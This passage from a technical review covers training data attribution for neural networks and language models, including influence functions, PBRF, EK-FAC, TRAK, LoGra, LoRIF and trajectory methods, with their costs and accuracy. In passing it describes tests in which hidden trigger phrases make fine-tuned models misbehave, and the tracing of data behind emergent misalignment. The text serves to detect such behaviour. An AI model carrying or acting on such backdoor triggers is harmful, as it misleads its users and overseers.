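Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agreed that influence functions often fail to predict retraining. They argued that this is mostly because the formula answers a different question, and split the mismatch into five parts:

- Starting point: the formula describes a shift from the current parameters, whereas a network retrained from scratch may settle somewhere else entirely.
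- Proximity: damping discourages the parameters from moving far.
- Convergence: if training stopped early, retraining to the end also measures the effect of the extra training.
- Linearisation: the formula uses a straight line where the true response is curved.
- Solver: the program computes the inverse only approximately.

Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in the ordinary sense. Across image classifiers, regression problems and a two-layer language model, these errors were much smaller than the effects of the starting point, proximity and convergence, with convergence having the largest effect for the language model.

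Stopping training early can distort a retraining test. In the example with three numbers, suppose training stops when θ is 2.5, before it reaches 3. Retraining to the end without 6 gives 1.5. Both values are half a unit from the query's value of 2, so the query's loss is the same and 6 appears to have had no effect. Finishing the training would have moved θ up by 0.5, and removing 6 moved it down by 1.5, but these changes had equal and opposite effects on the query's loss. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum of the training loss, the shift from unfinished training is roughly the same whichever example is removed, so it distorts the sizes of the effects more than their order.

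Bae and colleagues remove this distortion by giving the model new targets. Their proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, finds the parameters that minimise:

average difference from the current predictions on the training data − (1/n) × loss on *z* + (λ/2) × squared distance from the current parameters

Without the middle term, the current parameters would already be the best possible ones, so unfinished training is not a problem. The middle term makes the model worse at predicting *z*. The PBRF therefore measures how the model would change in response, with its other predictions and its parameters kept as close as possible to what they are now.

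Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared influence estimates with three measured effects. The table shows the rank correlations for five networks trained on handwritten digits, from a plain two-layer network (MLP) to deeper ones designed for images.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
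| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so these results are no evidence that influence functions predict retraining from scratch. The agreement with the PBRF is much better, partly because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from the formula's assumptions. This agreement shows that the approximation works, but it doesn't show whether the PBRF measures what people want to know.

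The PBRF is probably suitable for some purposes. Bae and colleagues found that it can identify wrongly labelled examples, where the aim is to find data that the current model handles oddly. But an author who wants credit, or a person who wants their data's influence removed, needs to know how a model that never saw the text would behave, which the PBRF does not measure.

The two papers also disagree about the effects of network width and depth. Basu and colleagues found that estimates were worse for wider and deeper networks, and blamed the straight-line approximation. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this approximation shrank as networks became wider, and saw no strong relationship with depth. Different tests may explain part of the conflict, because Basu and colleagues compared estimates with the effect of actually removing training examples rather than with the PBRF. Both papers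 mainly used small networks, so neither result may hold for a modern language model.

### Scaling up to 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to image models with 300 million parameters. The team included only the parameters in the layers that process each token separately, which make up most of a language model, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For most experiments, they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, a small part of the training data.

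They found that influence was concentrated, but no single passage dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached a score of 1, which would mean that another copy of the passage makes the whole response 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase in likelihood of about 11%, were rare. If the estimates are right, looking for the one passage behind a response will usually fail, because many passages each contributed a little.

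Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the PBRF. Retraining would have taken too much computation and, following Bae and colleagues, they considered it the wrong target anyway. They used several small regression and image tasks and five queries to the 810-million-parameter model, and measured correlations over 500 training examples. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. It was also far faster with many queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one.

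The check on language models therefore covered a model about one sixty-fourth the size of the largest one. Grosse and colleagues also do not address how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations, such as when a network forms a complex new mechanism. A passage that helped trigger such a change early in training could get a low score even if it was essential.

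### Poor results on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the methods on Llama 2 and Mistral, two openly available models with about 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added parameters without changing the original ones. They computed influence with LiSSA, with a faster method called DataInf, and with no Hessian. For comparison, they ranked training examples by activation similarity.

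Each task had an expected kind of training example that should rank first. For a harmful response, the top example should also be harmful. For emotion classification, sentence transformation and arithmetic, it should be of the same type as the model's output. In the last task, hidden trigger phrases made the model misbehave, and the top example should contain the same phrase. The table shows how often the top example matched, with ranges that cover both models and, for influence functions, all three methods.

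| Task | Influence functions | Similar activations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 82.5–95.0% | 97.5–100% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7–43.8% | 88.5–92.2% |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0–54.1% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 94.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0–82.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 16.3–42.6% | 95.7–100% |

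When 20 of 250 examples were harmful, picking one at random would have found a harmful one 8% of the time. For Llama 2, all three influence methods did worse. In one case, the model gave instructions for insider trading, and DataInf's top result was a harmless example about recycling paper.

Li and colleagues did not test individual examples by removing them, so most of their expected answers rest on what seems plausible. An example about anger may not be what taught the model to recognise anger. They did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected, and the selections based on activations worked better for emotions and sentence transformations. But examples that are useful for training a new model are not necessarily the ones that shaped the original model.

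The harmful-data task has a firmer basis. Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 0.48% of test prompts after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and to 90.48% when the data included harmful ones. The harmful examples mattered as a group, so a method that ranks harmless examples such as recycling advice above them has failed to detect an important influence.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures, one of which is that damping may overwhelm the curvature. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has few directions with any curvature, so its inverse after damping is close to a constant. Influence functions would then reduce to a dot product of gradients, and in most tests LiSSA's results were almost the same as those without a Hessian. But this argument holds only if the curvature is small compared with the damping term λ. With a curvature of 10 and a λ of 0.1, the correct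 divisor is 10.1, about a hundred times larger than λ alone. Li and colleagues illustrated their point with simulated matrices rather than the Hessian of a real language model.

Their next reason is that it is hard to know when fine-tuning has converged. As training went on, the accuracy of influence functions was low and unstable, while activation similarity continued to work well. This fits Bae and colleagues' view that unfinished training causes much of the trouble, but a user with one finished model cannot easily tell whether it was saved at a good point in training.

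Their most fundamental reason is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the influence formula multiplies the shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length but different directions can easily have opposite effects on a query.

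### How much the curvature matters

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently led to better influence scores in a controlled classification task. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' account of damping, which implies that improving the approximation would not help. Hong's result could have been different, because the formula's assumptions fail for neural networks and computing it more exactly might not have made the scores more accurate. Grosse and colleagues' comparison with the PBRF also suggests that better approximations help. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so their results may partly reflect the approximations they chose.

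Results were more mixed in a test with language models trained from scratch. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and another on the data without any examples of a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed examples, so a good attribution method should rank those examples highly.

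They also compared pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting a training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one cancels much of the influence that comes from what the two versions share, including the words "boy" and "hurt". The remainder should mostly reflect the grammar.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested a plain gradient comparison, the curvature correction that Chang and colleagues had used on their 8-billion-parameter model, and K-FAC, all with compressed gradients. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property itself. How often they did depended on the property, model size, and method. An example without the property can still be a correct result, since a model can learn a grammatical rule partly from related sentences, but it will disappoint a user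 who expects the top result to state the fact or show the pattern.

In their experience, the extra correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC did not clearly improve attribution, so they left it out. This is in tension with Hong's result. Compression may have obscured the detail that the correction is meant to recover, or the benefits of better curvature may depend on the task. Either way, a more accurate Hessian does not reliably make attribution more accurate in language models.

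### Pretraining followed by fine-tuning

The standard formula assumes a single training objective, but most chatbots are trained in several stages. Grosse and colleagues traced responses from a fine-tuned assistant using smaller models that had only been pretrained. Their results therefore concern how a response became possible, not why the assistant preferred it to another. They describe analyzing pretraining and fine-tuning together as important future work.

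In principle, the same derivation can be applied twice. Suppose fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty, (α/2) × squared distance from the pretrained parameters. If removing a pretraining passage shifts the pretrained parameters by Δ, the fine-tuned parameters shift by about:

α(K + αI)⁻¹Δ

Here K is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix, so αI adds α to the curvature in every direction. In directions where the fine-tuning loss is flat, the passage keeps its full effect. Where the curvature of the loss is nine times α, only a tenth of the effect remains, because the fine-tuning data largely determine the parameters in that direction.

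In the earlier example, pretraining on 1, 2 and 6 gives a θ of 3. Fine-tuning on the single number 5, with α = 1, then gives 4, halfway between 3 and 5. Without 6, pretraining would give 1.5 and fine-tuning 3.25. Removing 6 therefore changes the pretrained parameter by 1.5 but the fine-tuned one by only 0.75, half as much.

For a language model, this requires two inverse Hessians, and errors in the first carry over into the second. Fine-tuning also rarely includes an explicit penalty of this kind. Bae and colleagues note that stopping after a limited number of steps has a similar effect in simple cases, but nobody can determine the right value of α from a finished model.

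### Sampling instead of inverting

The Bayesian influence function avoids the Hessian altogether. It starts from the trained model and draws many slightly different versions of it at random, favouring those with a low training loss. For each version, a program records the loss on the training passage and the loss on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the passage supports the query:

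estimated effect of removing *z* = covariance of the loss on *z* and the loss on *q* across the sampled versions

If the probability of drawing a version falls exponentially with its total training loss, this covariance is the first-order change in the average query loss when the weight of *z* drops to zero. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface, it is almost the same as the classical influence function. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, it gives changes of +0.72, +0.39 and −0.94, compared with +0.67, +0.33 and −1.00 from the classical formula. Computing the covariance doesn't require an inverse, so flat directions no longer cause a division by zero.

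*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) adapts this idea to single trained networks by keeping the samples close to the trained parameters. It reports that the method matches the best classical influence functions, scales better with model size, and can handle models with billions of parameters. It recommends the method mainly for fine-grained, targeted questions, which need too few scores to justify the compute for preparing a method like EK-FAC.

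Keeping the samples close to the trained model also means that the method, like the PBRF, describes only models close to the trained one. It does not show what would have happened if training had started without the passage. Random sampling also adds noise. With 1,000 independent samples, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.03, which could hide the effect of a typical pretraining passage. Every sampled version has to process every passage under consideration, so 1,000 samples for a corpus of 365 million passages would mean running the model 365 billion times.

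## Making attribution affordable: compressed gradients and reusable indexes

A developer who expects many queries can compute the gradients of the training passages once, compress them and store them on disk in what researchers call an index. Each new query then requires computing only its own gradient and comparing it with the stored ones.

### What an index costs

An index requires a pass over the training data to compute the gradients, disk space to store them, and time for each query.

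*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* estimated in June 2024 that the indexing pass takes about as much compute as pretraining, because both run the model forwards and then backwards on every passage. The true figure is slightly higher because an index needs a separate gradient for every passage, while training needs only the total for each batch.

Storage depends on the size of both the model and the corpus. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and its corpus has a billion passages. A full gradient contains one number per parameter, so at two bytes a number the gradients take up:

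1 billion × 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 exabytes

That is 16 million terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers gives:

1 billion × 65,536 × 2 bytes = 131 terabytes

Seven 20-terabyte hard disks could hold this.

The simplest way to answer a query is to read the whole index and compare the query's gradient with every stored gradient. At 2 gigabytes per second, reading 131 terabytes takes about 18 hours. Several machines can split the work. Queries submitted together can also use the same read, so a thousand of them may take little longer than one.

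Someone with a fixed list of queries doesn't need an index. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library with a mode that computes each training gradient, scores it against the queries and discards it. This takes almost no disk space and avoids compression errors, but any new query requires another pass over the data.

### What random projection keeps and loses

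The usual way to compress gradients is random projection. To reduce a gradient to *k* numbers, a program draws *k* random lists of +1s and −1s, each as long as the gradient. Each compressed number is the dot product of the gradient with one list, divided by √k. The program uses the same lists for every passage and query.

This roughly preserves the dot product of two gradients, *g* and *h*. Multiplying the two results from one list, *r*, gives a sum of terms of the form:

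rᵢ × rⱼ × gᵢ × hⱼ

When *i* and *j* are the same, the two signs multiply to 1 and leave gᵢhᵢ. When they differ, the signs are equally likely to multiply to 1 or −1, so these terms average to zero. The expected total is therefore the original dot product, and using more lists brings the result closer to it. If both gradients have length 1 and point in nearly unrelated directions, the typical error is about 1/√k. This error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the same *k* gives the same accuracy for large and small models.

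Even small errors matter in a large corpus. Suppose one passage has a true similarity of 0.02 to the query and a billion others have none. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this many unrelated passages would score above 0.02 by chance:

| Numbers kept per gradient | Typical error | Unrelated passages above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 260 million |
| 16,384 | 0.0078 | 5 million |
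| 65,536 | 0.0039 | 150 |
| 262,144 | 0.0020 | none |

With 65,536 numbers, the only relevant passage would probably not appear among the top ten results.

Projection distorts influence functions more than plain gradient dot products, because influence functions also divide by curvature and projection mixes directions of high and low curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradients of the passage and the query are both (1, 1). The correct product is 1/100 + 1/1 = 1.01, nearly all of it from the second parameter. If the projection adds the two parameters together, both gradients become 2 and the curvature becomes 101. The product falls to 4/101, or about 0.04, because the large curvature now divides the second parameter's contribution too.

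In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested gradient compression on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Compressing gradients to 1/1,024 of their full size gave an LDS of 0.14, compared with 0.21 at 1/256 and 0.31 at 1/64. EK-FAC, which does not compress gradients, reached 0.39. Even the 1/64 version has about 1.3 million numbers per passage. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 65,536 numbers is about 1/122,000 of the gradient. Larger models may tolerate stronger compression, but the retraining needed to check this would be extremely expensive.

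### Fewer trained models: TRAK

When Park and colleagues developed TRAK in 2023, the most accurate attribution methods required thousands of trained models. One of these, datamodels, trains models on random subsets of the data and fits a score for each example that predicts the results. TRAK replaces most of this training with a calculation in five steps:

1. Approximate the model's output as a straight-line function of its parameters. The network can then be treated as a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with gradients as its inputs.
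2. Compress the gradients by random projection.
3. Estimate each example's effect with a standard formula for logistic regression.
4. Repeat this with several models trained on random subsets, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero, on the assumption that each output depends on only a few examples.

The formula in step 3 is:

score(z, q) = φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z) × (1 − p(z))

Here φ is a compressed gradient of the model's output, Φ is the table of compressed gradients for all training examples, and p(z) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for *z*. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and has only k × k entries. Training examples with p(z) near 1 score close to zero because their loss hardly affects the parameters.

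In tests on image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model, TRAK matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It was worse than BM25 at finding text that stated a fact. Park and colleagues measured this on the fact-tracing benchmark using mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a passage stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.42 and BM25 scored 0.77, although removing the passages TRAK chose from the training data damaged the model's answers more than removing those BM25 chose.

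Step 4 is a problem for large language models. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) calls it impractical to train, store and run even tens of independent models at very large scale. Park and colleagues found that several checkpoints from one training run, or models that had not finished training, worked nearly as well. The later methods LoGra and LoRIF use only the final model.

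### One query for a whole task: LESS

A developer choosing fine-tuning data usually cares about a task rather than a single output, so the LESS method averages the gradients of several examples of the task and uses the average as one query. Ranking the training data then takes one comparison per passage, however many examples represent the task. But the average can hide conflicting effects, since a passage that helps half of the examples and harms the other half equally would score zero.

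LESS also accounts for the optimiser used in training. Most developers use one such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter whose gradients are usually around 0.01 can move as far as one whose gradients are usually around 1. Comparing raw gradients would give the second parameter far more weight than it had in training. LESS compares the query's gradient with the step Adam would have taken for each training example, using an index of gradients from several checkpoints.

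Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, tried a related way of choosing data while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model. At every step, they scored the examples in the current batch by comparing their gradients with those of a target task (summarising conversations), then dropped the lower-scoring half. Ranking the examples separately for each layer gave a perplexity of 5.11 on the target task, compared with 6.31 for training on everything (lower is better). This shows that the scores are useful for selecting data, but not that they explain individual outputs.

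### Cheaper projection: LoGra and GraSS

Random projection itself takes a lot of computation for large models. Reducing a gradient of 8 billion numbers to 65,536 requires over 500 trillion random signs, and the program must compute the full gradient before compressing it. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra to avoid both problems. The aim was to credit or pay the people whose data trained a model.

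Like K-FAC, LoGra handles a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. It compresses the inputs with one small random matrix and the output gradients with another, then multiplies the two results for each token and sums the products over the passage. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, compressing each side to 64 numbers gives a 64 × 64 gradient. The two random matrices together have about 524,000 entries. Ordinary projection to the same size would need a matrix with 69 billion entries, as well as the full gradient of nearly 17 million numbers.

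*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* reports that LoGra was about as accurate as more compute-intensive methods in tests of what happens when the training data changes. It also reports that LoGra worked efficiently with models of billions of parameters.

GraSS aims to speed up projection by dropping most of the numbers in a gradient and then applying a random matrix that is mostly zeros, which removes most of the multiplications. A simpler version keeps a random selection of the gradient's entries. This could miss a few large, important entries, whereas each number in an ordinary projection combines all the entries. Liu and colleagues tested random selection with a method that follows the training run. Keeping 8,192 entries per layer instead of 512 improved agreement with retraining for all three of their models, but scoring took two to three times as long.

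### Less to store and read: LoRIF

A LoGra query spends most of its time reading the index. Li and colleagues found that loading gradients took 96% of the query time on GPT2-small. Their method, LoRIF, shrinks LoGra's index by storing an approximation of each compressed gradient.

A 64 × 64 gradient contains 4,096 numbers. If every row were a multiple of the same list of 64 numbers, the gradient could be stored as that list and 64 multipliers, or 128 numbers. LoRIF stores the closest approximation of this kind, called a rank-1 approximation, or a sum of several such matrices for a higher rank.

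A rank-1 approximation is crude. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues tested, it captured only 31–39% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the type of layer. On GPT2-small, it reduced LoGra's largest index from 575 to 8 gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 gigabytes each), but the LDS fell from 0.31 to 0.19. LoRIF compensates with a larger projection. Doubling both dimensions of the projected gradient matrix quadruples its size but only doubles the size of its rank-1 approximation. Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a larger projection improved the scores more than a higher rank did.

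A larger projection also requires a larger curvature matrix. For one layer of GPT2-small, projecting the gradient to 147,456 numbers would require an 87-gigabyte matrix at four bytes per entry. LoRIF instead finds the few thousand directions in which the training gradients are strongest. It divides by the measured curvature plus the damping term λ in those directions, and by λ alone in all others. With 4,096 directions, this takes about 2.4 gigabytes.

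Li and colleagues ran LoGra, LoRIF and EK-FAC on the same hardware. The projection column gives the size of each gradient after projection, before any rank approximation. A batch is 487 queries for GPT2-small and 1,000 for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B.

| Model and data | Method | Projection | Index | Time to build | Time per batch | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 233,000 passages | EK-FAC | none | 2.1 GiB* | 7 hours | 20 hours* | LDS 0.39 |
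| GPT2-small | LoGra | 1/64 | 575 GiB | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | LDS 0.31 |
| GPT2-small | LoRIF, rank 32 | 1/16 | 511 GiB | 6 hours | 287 seconds | LDS 0.34 |
| GPT2-small | LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16 | 17 GiB | 48 minutes | 26 seconds | LDS 0.21 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGra | 1/16,384 | 1,639 GiB | 68 hours | 782 seconds | Tail-patch 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16,384 | 81 GiB | 68 hours | 36 seconds | Tail-patch 0.50% |
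| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/256 | 647 GiB | 72 hours | 470 seconds | Tail-patch 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGra | 1/262,144 | 1,815 GiB | 180 hours† | 1,088 seconds | Tail-patch 0.18%† |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/65,536 | 334 GiB | 186 hours† | 223 seconds | Tail-patch 0.26%† |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/4,096 | 1,335 GiB | 200 hours† | 844 seconds | Tail-patch 0.39%† |

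\* EK-FAC is not directly comparable because it stores only curvature and recomputes the training gradients for every batch.
† Apertus-70B is not directly comparable with OLMo-3-7B because its index needed two processors to build, and its tail-patch test used a lower learning rate and 48 training examples instead of 8.

LDS and tail-patch scores are on different scales, so the table cannot show whether attribution becomes more or less faithful as models grow. Even LDS scores can differ greatly between papers. For EK-FAC on GPT-2 with Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues obtained 0.39 with a model they trained from scratch, while Quirke and colleagues obtained 0.26 with one they fine-tuned.

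On each model, LoRIF usually offers a much better trade-off than LoGra. On OLMo-3-7B, its smallest index took up a twentieth of the space of LoGra's and had a similar tail-patch score. The advantage is less clear for LoRIF's most accurate GPT2-small index, which was only slightly smaller than LoGra's and took longer to build and query. LoRIF's developers ran the comparison and chose the settings for both methods.

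LoRIF saves disk space and waiting time, but not necessarily total computing time. Its smaller Apertus-70B index took six hours longer to build than LoGra's, so it saves time overall only after about 25 batches, or 25,000 queries. The larger index saves time only after 295 batches. An auditor with a hundred queries would benefit mainly from shorter waits.

The evidence that LoRIF is faithful for large models is indirect. Retraining was practical only for GPT2-small. There, methods with a high LDS also tended to have high tail-patch scores, except for one method based on activation similarity. Li and colleagues cite this to support using tail-patch scores on large models, but Apertus-70B has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT2-small. They also removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and trained GPT2-small with 50 pairs of random seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average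 rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGra.

### Reducing the cost of the pass

All of these methods still require a pass over the training data. On OLMo-3-7B, computing and storing the gradients took at least 67 hours with every setting of LoGra and LoRIF. Li and colleagues limited the computation by cutting each example to 1,024 tokens, or 512 for Apertus-70B, so their indexes contain nothing from the later parts of long examples.

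Influence-preserving proxy models (IProX) are meant to reduce the computation in the pass itself by computing gradients on a smaller model that stands in for the large one. The work per passage is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter proxy would cut the computation to about an eighth. But the scores would be faithful to the large model only if both models depended on the training data in similar ways. That may not hold, because Chang and colleagues found that the type of passage with the highest influence changed as models grew. A proxy designed to preserve influence may do better than an ordinary small model. A developer could check this by scoring a sample of passages with both the proxy and the large model.

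Another option is to save gradients while training the model. Quirke and colleagues estimate that doing this with Bergson makes training 17% slower, which adds much less time than a separate pass would. However, each saved gradient reflects the model as it was when it processed a given passage, while the influence formula uses gradients from the finished model. A passage seen early in training may therefore get a misleading score if the model later changed a lot.

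### What the software makes practical

Bergson and dattri-LLM, both from 2026, combine many of these methods in free software. A Bergson user can build an index with one command, which needs a model name, a dataset in a standard format and a place to save the results, according to the library's *Gradient Collection* guide. Bergson's page on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, links to a demonstration that finds deliberately corrupted training examples in about five minutes on a T4, a modest graphics processor.

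Bergson also accepts queries about behaviour that is hard to express as a loss. The user generates several responses to a prompt, and another language model scores them for how strongly they show the behaviour. Each response's score sets its weight in the query's gradient. Researchers used this to find the training data behind emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more broadly. Quirke and colleagues report that removing this data reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as removing examples chosen by WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

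dattri-LLM saves computation by choosing between two exact ways of representing a gradient. It can either build the full matrix for a layer or keep the inputs and output gradients separate. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a 512-token passage needs 4.2 million numbers in separate form and 16.8 million as a matrix. For passages of more than 2,048 tokens, the matrix is smaller. The library estimates which form needs less work for each layer and operation. It can also collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to the training loop.

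Large models still need expensive hardware. On a machine with eight A100 processors, Quirke and colleagues could score training data for models of up to 72 billion parameters by comparing gradients directly, but only up to 14 billion with EK-FAC. Liu and colleagues ran both methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four newer H200 processors, using compressed gradients. They report that dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest competing library. Part of its advantage over Bergson on EK-FAC came from compression, which Bergson did not use with EK-FAC. Each run covered only 512 passages, so the test shows that the model fits in memory and how fast scoring runs, but it does not show that a large corpus has been indexed with a model this size.

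The user also needs considerable technical skill to choose the projection size, the damping and the approximation of the curvature, and a poor choice may still produce a list of passages that looks reasonable. Installing the software can be difficult too. Quirke and colleagues could not test GraSS because it was incompatible with their version of CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia processors. They also had to modify an older library, dattri, before its version of EK-FAC would work on language models. An author or lawyer would therefore probably need a specialist to build the index, even if querying it afterwards took only one command.

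### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning data, as *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* predicted in 2024. A fine-tuning dataset is usually thousands of times smaller than a pretraining corpus, so a developer can store more numbers per gradient and compare the query with every example. Li and colleagues believe they were the first to build a reusable influence-function index for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the index covers only the 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. If the model learned a fact in pretraining, a query about that fact will still return a ranked list of fine-tuning examples, even though the model may not have learned the fact from any of them.

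The 2024 estimate for frontier models, the most capable models available, was based on 60 billion training sequences. Storing each sequence's gradient as 16,384 one-byte numbers would take about one petabyte (a thousand terabytes). Queries would take longer than generating the answer but would still be feasible for a large company.

The results for Apertus-70B allow a rough check of these figures. If all costs grew in proportion to the number of sequences, LoRIF's smaller index would require the following for 60 billion sequences of up to 512 tokens:

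| Cost | For 3.8 million examples | For 60 billion sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Pass over the data | 372 processor-hours | 5.9 million processor-hours |
| Storage | 334 GiB | 5.7 petabytes |
| One batch of 1,000 queries | 223 seconds | 41 days on one machine |

The pass would take about 24 days on 10,000 H200 processors, which is consistent with the 2024 view that indexing is a project on the scale of pretraining. LoRIF doesn't change that scale because it still needs a gradient for every passage. Storage would be almost six times the 2024 estimate, or about 23 times with LoRIF's larger index, which had the better tail-patch score. A company that can train such a model could presumably afford the disks.

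Query time appears longer than the 2024 estimate, but the two figures are based on different kinds of search. LoRIF compares the query with every stored gradient, so a batch would take about an hour even if split across 1,000 machines. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* assumed an approximate search that checks only a small part of the index, which Bergson now offers. Such a search can miss some of the highest-scoring passages, adding to the errors from compression.

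Chang and colleagues showed that pretraining data can be indexed on a smaller scale. Their index covers almost a hundred times as many examples as the Apertus-70B index, but for a much smaller model. They checked its results with extra training steps rather than retraining, and Li and colleagues leave tests at pretraining scale to future work. The 2024 estimate was that efficient and accurate attribution for frontier models would take two to five years, with the accuracy of compressed gradients as the main uncertainty. Storing and searching an index now takes considerably fewer resources than it did then, but the accuracy of compressed gradients at frontier scale is still unknown.

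## Following an example through the training run

An index built from the finished model does not record when the model saw each passage. If a corpus contains two copies of a passage, one used near the start of training and one near the end, influence functions give both the same score, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* points out. Yet later training may have erased most of what the model learned from the early copy. Trajectory-based methods try to account for this by following a passage's effect through the recorded steps of training.

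### Removing an example from one step

Suppose the model saw passage *z* at step *s*. To measure its trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, a developer repeats the run with the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, but leaves *z* out of the batch at step *s*. The effect on a query *q* is:

loss on *q* after the repeated run − loss on *q* after the original run

A positive result again means that *z* helped. Because the random choices stay fixed, chance has almost no effect on the difference, but the result applies only to that one run.

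Measuring this directly means retraining from step *s* for every passage. SGD-influence estimates it instead. The name comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, which subtracts the batch's gradient multiplied by a learning rate. The estimate is:

ηₛ × ∇L(q, θ) · M ∇L(z, θₛ)

Each factor has a plain meaning:

- ∇L(z, θₛ) is the gradient of *z* at the moment the model saw it, rather than at the end of training.
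- ηₛ is the learning rate at that step, which sets how far the gradient moved the model. If training averages the gradients in a batch, it also has to be divided by the batch size.
- M describes what all the later steps did to that movement. It is the product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over every later step *t*, where Hₜ is the Hessian for that step's batch.
- ∇L(q, θ) is the query's gradient in the finished model, which converts the remaining shift into a change in loss.

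The factor M comes from a short argument. If removing *z* shifts the parameters by Δ, the next batch's gradient changes by about HₜΔ and the next update by ηₜHₜΔ, which leaves a shift of (I − ηₜHₜ)Δ. Later training can therefore erase, preserve or amplify a passage's effect, depending on the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step keeps 90% of the shift, so 0.5% is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% is left. With a curvature of −0.5, the shift grows by 5% per step and is more than eleven times as large after 50 steps.

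The numbers 1, 2 and 6 from the earlier example show why order matters. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves the parameter halfway to the current number. In the order 6, 1, 2, the parameter goes to 3, then 2, and stays at 2. Removing the 6 lowers the final value by 0.75, to 1.25. In the order 1, 2, 6, the parameter ends at 3.625, and removing the 6 lowers the final value by 2.375, about three times as much.

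Influence functions are a special case of this calculation. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* derives them by averaging SGD-influence over every step at which *z* could have appeared. The derivation treats the parameters, curvature and learning rate as constant, although all three change in real training. For a single curvature H, the average contains the sum 1 + (1 − ηH) + (1 − ηH)² + …, which approaches 1/(ηH), so influence functions divide by curvature.

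### Shortcuts that skip steps

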